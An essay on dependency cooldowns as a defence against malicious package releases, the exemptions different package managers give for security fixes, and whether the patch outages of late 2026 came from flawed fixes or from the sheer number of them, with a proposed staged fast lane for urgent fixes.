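Attackers exploit this by taking over the account of a popular package's maintainer. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how, in September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving away login details. The attacker then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together are downloaded more than two billion times a week. The added code changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside web applications. npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours.

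Two hours is long enough to reach many projects. A bot that checks for updates once a day at a random time has about an 8% chance (2 in 24) of checking while the poisoned version is available. Among 10,000 projects that use the package with such a bot, about 830 would pick it up. A pipeline that fetches the newest version every half hour would certainly pick it up.

Tests, canaries and rollbacks may come too late to stop a malicious package. Many packages can run a script during installation, before any test starts, and the machines that build software often hold passwords and keys for other systems, which the script can steal. Tests may also pass because the package still does its normal job. Even if a canary reveals the problem, a rollback cannot retrieve a stolen key. An attacker can use such keys to poison the victim's own packages, which then infect further companies. Schneider's *Dependency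 cooldowns* follows one such campaign from March to June 2026. The campaign's victims included one of Microsoft's own Python packages and an extension for the code editor VS Code, which contained a backdoor for 18 minutes.

### The cooldown rule

A dependency cooldown refuses any version younger than a set number of days:

install a version only if time now − time of publication ≥ cooldown

If the newest version is too new, the tool picks the most recent one that is old enough. The project stays a few days behind but keeps receiving updates. The engineer William Woodruff argued for this rule in November 2025. Willison (2025) adds in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that the risk is greatest for anyone who automatically installs updates on the day of release.

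Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, traces how quickly cooldowns spread. Dependabot has offered one since July 2025 and now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. The JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn added cooldowns in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. Snyk, a security company, applies a fixed 21-day wait to its automatic upgrades. VS Code waits only two hours before updating an extension.

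Teams can also set different waits for different kinds of update. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists this among the benefits GitHub intended, along with fewer update notices. A team might wait 14 days before installing a major version, which can change how a package works, and three days before installing a small fix.

The setting is easy to get wrong. In the sample configurations from Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*, a week is "7" for npm but "10080" for pnpm, which counts in minutes. A developer or coding agent who copied the 7 from npm to pnpm would create a seven-minute cooldown, which pnpm would presumably accept without an error. Some teams therefore check the setting automatically with tools such as zizmor, which flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days.

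A cooldown set in the update bot covers only the bot's own updates. Nesbitt points out that somebody can still run an install command and get a version that is ten minutes old. A coding agent can do the same while working on an unrelated task, so an unattended system needs the cooldown in the installer or in the company's own copy of the registry, where the agent cannot skip it.

A cooldown also depends on a reliable date. npm and PyPI record when they received each version. For GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps in a release pipeline, Dependabot instead uses the date of the underlying edit, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. An attacker can also move an existing version label to different code, as the group that Schneider describes did with a widely used release tool in June 2026. To guard against that, a project has to specify the exact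 fingerprint of the code it wants, because an old label may point to new code.

### Letting security fixes through

If a new version repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, a cooldown keeps the flaw open. Most tools therefore have some way around the wait:

| Tool | How an urgent fix gets through |
|---|---|
| Dependabot | Security updates skip the cooldown automatically. |
| pnpm, Yarn and npm | The team lists packages that do not have to wait. |
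| Bundler, for Ruby | The user sets the cooldown to zero for one run. |
| Hex, for Elixir | The wait ends automatically for a package if the installed version has a published flaw or its maintainers have withdrawn it. |
| Cargo, for Rust (experimental) | The user names the exact version to install. |

Some of these exemptions are wider than they need to be. If the online shop sets its cooldown to zero to repair one package, the same run may also fetch brand-new versions of other packages, including a poisoned one. A permanent exemption for one package is also risky, because it still applies if an attacker takes over that package months later. Cargo's method is narrower, since it admits one version and keeps the rule for everything else. An automatic system could do the same by exempting only the version listed as the fix in a security advisory.

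Automatic exemptions also depend on someone publishing an advisory. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the bot treats the release as an ordinary update and waits. An attacker who compares the two versions may find the flaw during those three days.

### How soon people find poisoned versions

Woodruff reviewed ten past attacks. According to Nesbitt, eight of them had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have protected most users. With only ten cases, the true share of such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, assuming the ten were a random selection.

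Evidence from 2026 covers more cases and supports the same conclusion. On 31 March an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a package for sending web requests. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 41 malicious releases and finds that a strict one-day cooldown keeps out 36 of them, or 88%. A longer wait could keep out at most the other five. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first day, but each further day delays good updates just as much.

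GitHub's review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 similarly concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious versions, though it doesn't give an exact share. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) recommends a one-week cooldown because developers rarely need a release less than a week old. Semgrep sells security tools, but a cooldown is free, so the company has little commercial interest in recommending one.

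Checking where a release came from has so far worked less well. Some projects publish records showing that their usual build system produced a version, and pnpm can flag a release that lacks the records its predecessors had. The same study of malicious releases found that only 17.5% of attacked packages had any such records beforehand. Of the 17 malicious releases that pnpm flagged, 15 would have passed if the attackers had added the missing records. Attackers can't similarly make a new upload look a week old to npm.

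All these samples exclude undiscovered attacks, so the true protection is lower by an unknown amount. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Attackers can also adapt, for example by keeping malicious code inactive for four days if most companies wait three.

### What happens if everyone waits

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that cooldowns depend on other people getting hacked first. People who install new versions right away become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone else. If they all adopted cooldowns too, nobody would be left to discover the attack, and waiting would only postpone it. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, also doubts that waiting is a real solution to malicious packages.

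The usual reply is that scanners and security researchers examine new versions soon after publication, whether or not anyone has installed them. GitHub's database gained more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day, and ordinary users are unlikely to have found that many on their own. But the figure covers all malicious packages, including ones hardly anyone uses, so it doesn't show how often scanners are the first to catch a poisoned version of a popular package. Scanners also miss some attacks. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a common compression tool, while investigating why logins had become slow.

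The strength of Paterson's objection depends on how many attacks only a victim would notice. Suppose attackers poison 100 versions, each of a package that 10,000 projects use. Scanners find 80 of them after one day. The other 20 come to light one day after the first projects install them. Every project installs a version as soon as its wait ends, which gives these totals:

| Rule for all projects | Installations of the 80 | Installations of the 20 | Total |
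|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Seven days | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| A random wait of up to seven days | 114,000 | 29,000 | 143,000 |
| One day, then a random wait of up to six more | 0 | 33,000 | 33,000 |

Even if everyone waits a week, harm falls by 80%, because the scanners can detect harmful versions before anyone installs them. Waiting doesn't help with the 20 versions the scanners miss, since every project then installs them on the same day.

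Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* favours releasing each version to users gradually. The random waits in the table are one way to do this, with the first few projects to update serving as a canary for the rest. If the registry draws a new random order for each version, no project is always first. In this example, random waits work best after a fixed first day that gives scanners time to check the version. The fixed day would be less useful if scanners found few attacks or needed a week to find them.

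Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* raises a different problem, which is that a waiting period delays a maintainer's urgent fix as well as an attacker's release. Sonatype sells tools that try to tell the two apart, but its point is sound, and it became more important in 2026 as AI models found large numbers of security flaws.

### The outages of November 2026

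*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

Then, within a week in mid-November, outages affected Microsoft 365, US air traffic, Apple's services, several banks and the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private conversations, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were responsible. Stanciuc notes that The Next Web had not verified the report. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official from the same report, who said that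 organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, gave a similar explanation, linking badly implemented patches to both the NSA outage and the banking outages, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that real-time security patching prompted by AI was causing the recent banking glitches, and that customers' money was safe (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). On 5 December, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank's outage followed a failed software upgrade and that "we made a mistake on how we did it" (Hong, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says JPMorgan's outage was its own mistake*).

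Dimon's explanation is compatible with the bank's statement on 16 November, the day of the outage. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, quote a spokesman who blamed a software bug in an on-premise hardware system. An upgrade can easily introduce or expose such a bug. Dimon linked the failure to the rush to improve security, but Hong's account does not establish that this upgrade was a security fix.

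It is also unclear which faults Moynihan was explaining. Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America's own services were working on 16 November and that its customers had trouble only in transactions with Chase, but Forlini lists Bank of America among the banks that had outages that week. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress on 18 November that nothing so far indicated the outages were connected.

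By early December, neither the banks nor the NSA had published a technical review like those from Cloudflare, AWS and Microsoft. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the failed updates went out in stages, what the health checks measured or why a rollback did not end the outages sooner. The timing of the outages is weak evidence of a shared cause, since the Microsoft 365 failure in the same week came from a defect present since July. The public statements attribute the outages to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found, but do not say that AI wrote or installed the failed updates.

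### Bad patches, or too many of them?

Dimon said that most companies were changing their systems at ten times the earlier pace and could therefore expect ten times as many errors, other things being equal. Dimon also said that staff were tired after keeping up this pace for six months. If tiredness raised the failure rate per change by half, errors would rise 15-fold.

Changes can also interfere with one another. Ten changes in one day form 45 possible pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Faults caused by two changes interacting could therefore become about 110 times as common, although most pairs affect unrelated systems.

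The people Forlini interviewed disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, calls the outages a failure of implementation. An AI model may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the repair will break, and the person who approves the repair sees a recommendation but not the affected systems. On this view, companies need better tests and a clearer record of which systems depend on which.

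Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blames a "deluge of patches" for some of the outages. If the number of patches is the main problem, testing each one better will help less than rushing fewer of them into use. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts that staff lack the time to test everything but regards this as a necessary phase. Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair old software, and compares the disruption to closing a bridge to mend a crack.

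A bank could test the first two explanations with its own records. Suppose it used to have two failures in 1,000 patches. If it now has 20 in 10,000, the failure rate is unchanged and the extra failures come from installing more patches. If it has 60 in 10,000, each patch is three times as likely to fail, which suggests poorer testing or riskier patches. No bank has published such figures. Steinhauer's prediction will take longer to test, and it could prove wrong even if companies repair their old code, because AI is also helping them write new code much faster.

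### Why one waiting period is a poor rule

A longer wait gives other people time to discover a bad update, but it also gives attackers time to use a flaw that the update repairs. Waiting one more day is worthwhile if:

chance that the day reveals a bad update × harm it would do > chance of an attack through the flaw that day × harm of the attack

The right-hand side is zero for an update that fixes no security flaw, and waiting only delays new features and ordinary repairs. It can become large within hours when an update fixes a flaw that criminals are already exploiting across the internet. A single cooldown would therefore be too short for ordinary updates or too long for urgent security fixes.

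Most security flaws fall between these extremes. The Straits Times cites figures from the security company VulnCheck, which counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. That percentage is a minimum, because some attacks remain unknown and attackers may yet exploit other flaws. It also doesn't measure a particular company's chance of being attacked, which depends on what software the company runs and whether outsiders can reach that software.

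Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws to repair and 14 of them are ones that attackers use. If engineers rush a fix into place within six hours, it has a 1% chance of causing an outage. If they test it for a week, the chance is 0.1%. The company can treat all the fixes alike, or rush only the 50 that look most dangerous. Suppose those 50 include 12 of the 14:

| Policy | Expected outages from fixes | Total days for which exploited flaws stay open |
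|---|---|---|
| Rush all 1,000 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Test all 1,000 for a week | 1 | 98 |
| Rush 50 and test the other 950 | about 1.5 | 17 |

Sorting the fixes removes most of the exposure and adds about half an outage. The benefit depends almost entirely on how well the company sorts them. If it chose the 50 at random, they would include fewer than one of the 14 on average, and exploited flaws would stay open for about 93 days in total, only slightly less than if it tested everything for a week.

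A list of known attacks is a useful starting point for ranking flaws, but it includes a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it. Engineers can also ask whether anyone has published a working attack, whether outsiders can reach the vulnerable program and what an intruder could do there. A moderate flaw in the shop's public login page may deserve a faster fix than a severe one in a program on an isolated machine.

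Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has long varied its waits in this way. New package versions first enter a branch called "unstable", whose users have chosen to receive them first. Nesbitt explains that they then move automatically to the "testing" branch after 2 to 10 days, depending on their urgency and on whether the package has tests. Even the most urgent of these updates waits two days while users of the unstable branch try it.

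### A fast lane that keeps its stages

Yuval Itzchakov, whose company A Security sells security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often enter core systems within hours, without the full testing cycle. These patches may change the parts that every other program relies on, so they can do more damage than an ordinary update. A fast lane should therefore shorten the waits and keep the checks, as Amazon's emergency releases do. For the online shop with 1,000 servers, it might work as follows:

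1. A fixed program admits a fix only if there is evidence of danger, such as a known attack on software that the shop exposes to the internet. The word "urgent" in a release note is not enough, because an attacker could write it.
2. The program exempts the exact repaired version from the cooldown. All other packages stay as they are.
3. If possible, a temporary measure protects the shop in the meantime. A firewall rule might block the attack, or the shop might turn off the vulnerable function.
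4. The fix passes the most important tests, including placing an order and taking a payment.
5. It goes to 10 servers for 15 minutes, to 100 for half an hour, to 500 for an hour and then to the rest. A failed health check starts a rollback.
6. The slower tests continue after the release, so that engineers can still find less obvious faults.

The rollout in step 5 takes an hour and three-quarters, but the average server stays vulnerable for only about 72 minutes because many receive the fix earlier. However, if an intruder can steal the whole customer database through any one server, the shop remains exposed until the last server has the fix. Rolling out in stages means that a fix that crashes servers within a few minutes disables 1% of them instead of all. The short stages can detect only severe faults like this one, but when criminals are already using the security flaw, waiting for the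 health checks to find smaller faults may do more harm than the faults themselves.

The fast lane should release one fix at a time to any group of servers, so that a failed health check points to a single change. If the 1,400 flaws that Microsoft fixed in October resembled those VulnCheck counted, attackers would be known to use about 19 of them. Releasing those 19 fixes one after another would take about 33 hours. Releasing all 1,400 would take 102 days, so a fast lane that accepted every fix would soon build up a backlog, and engineers under pressure would be tempted to skip the stages. In practice, Microsoft combines many Windows fixes in one monthly package, so customers cannot install only the 19, but they can choose which machines receive the package first, for example those that outsiders can reach.

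Rollback is also more dangerous here than for an ordinary update, because it reopens the flaw. If the canary fails at night, the pipeline can return those ten servers to the old version, stop the rollout and leave the firewall rule in place until an engineer arrives. If no temporary measure exists, the pipeline needs a fixed rule for whether to keep the vulnerable service running or close part of it. The shop could keep showing its catalogue but stop accepting logins. Managers should make that choice in advance for each service. A few hours without orders may cost the shop less than a stolen database, but a hospital may be unable to shut down its patient records.
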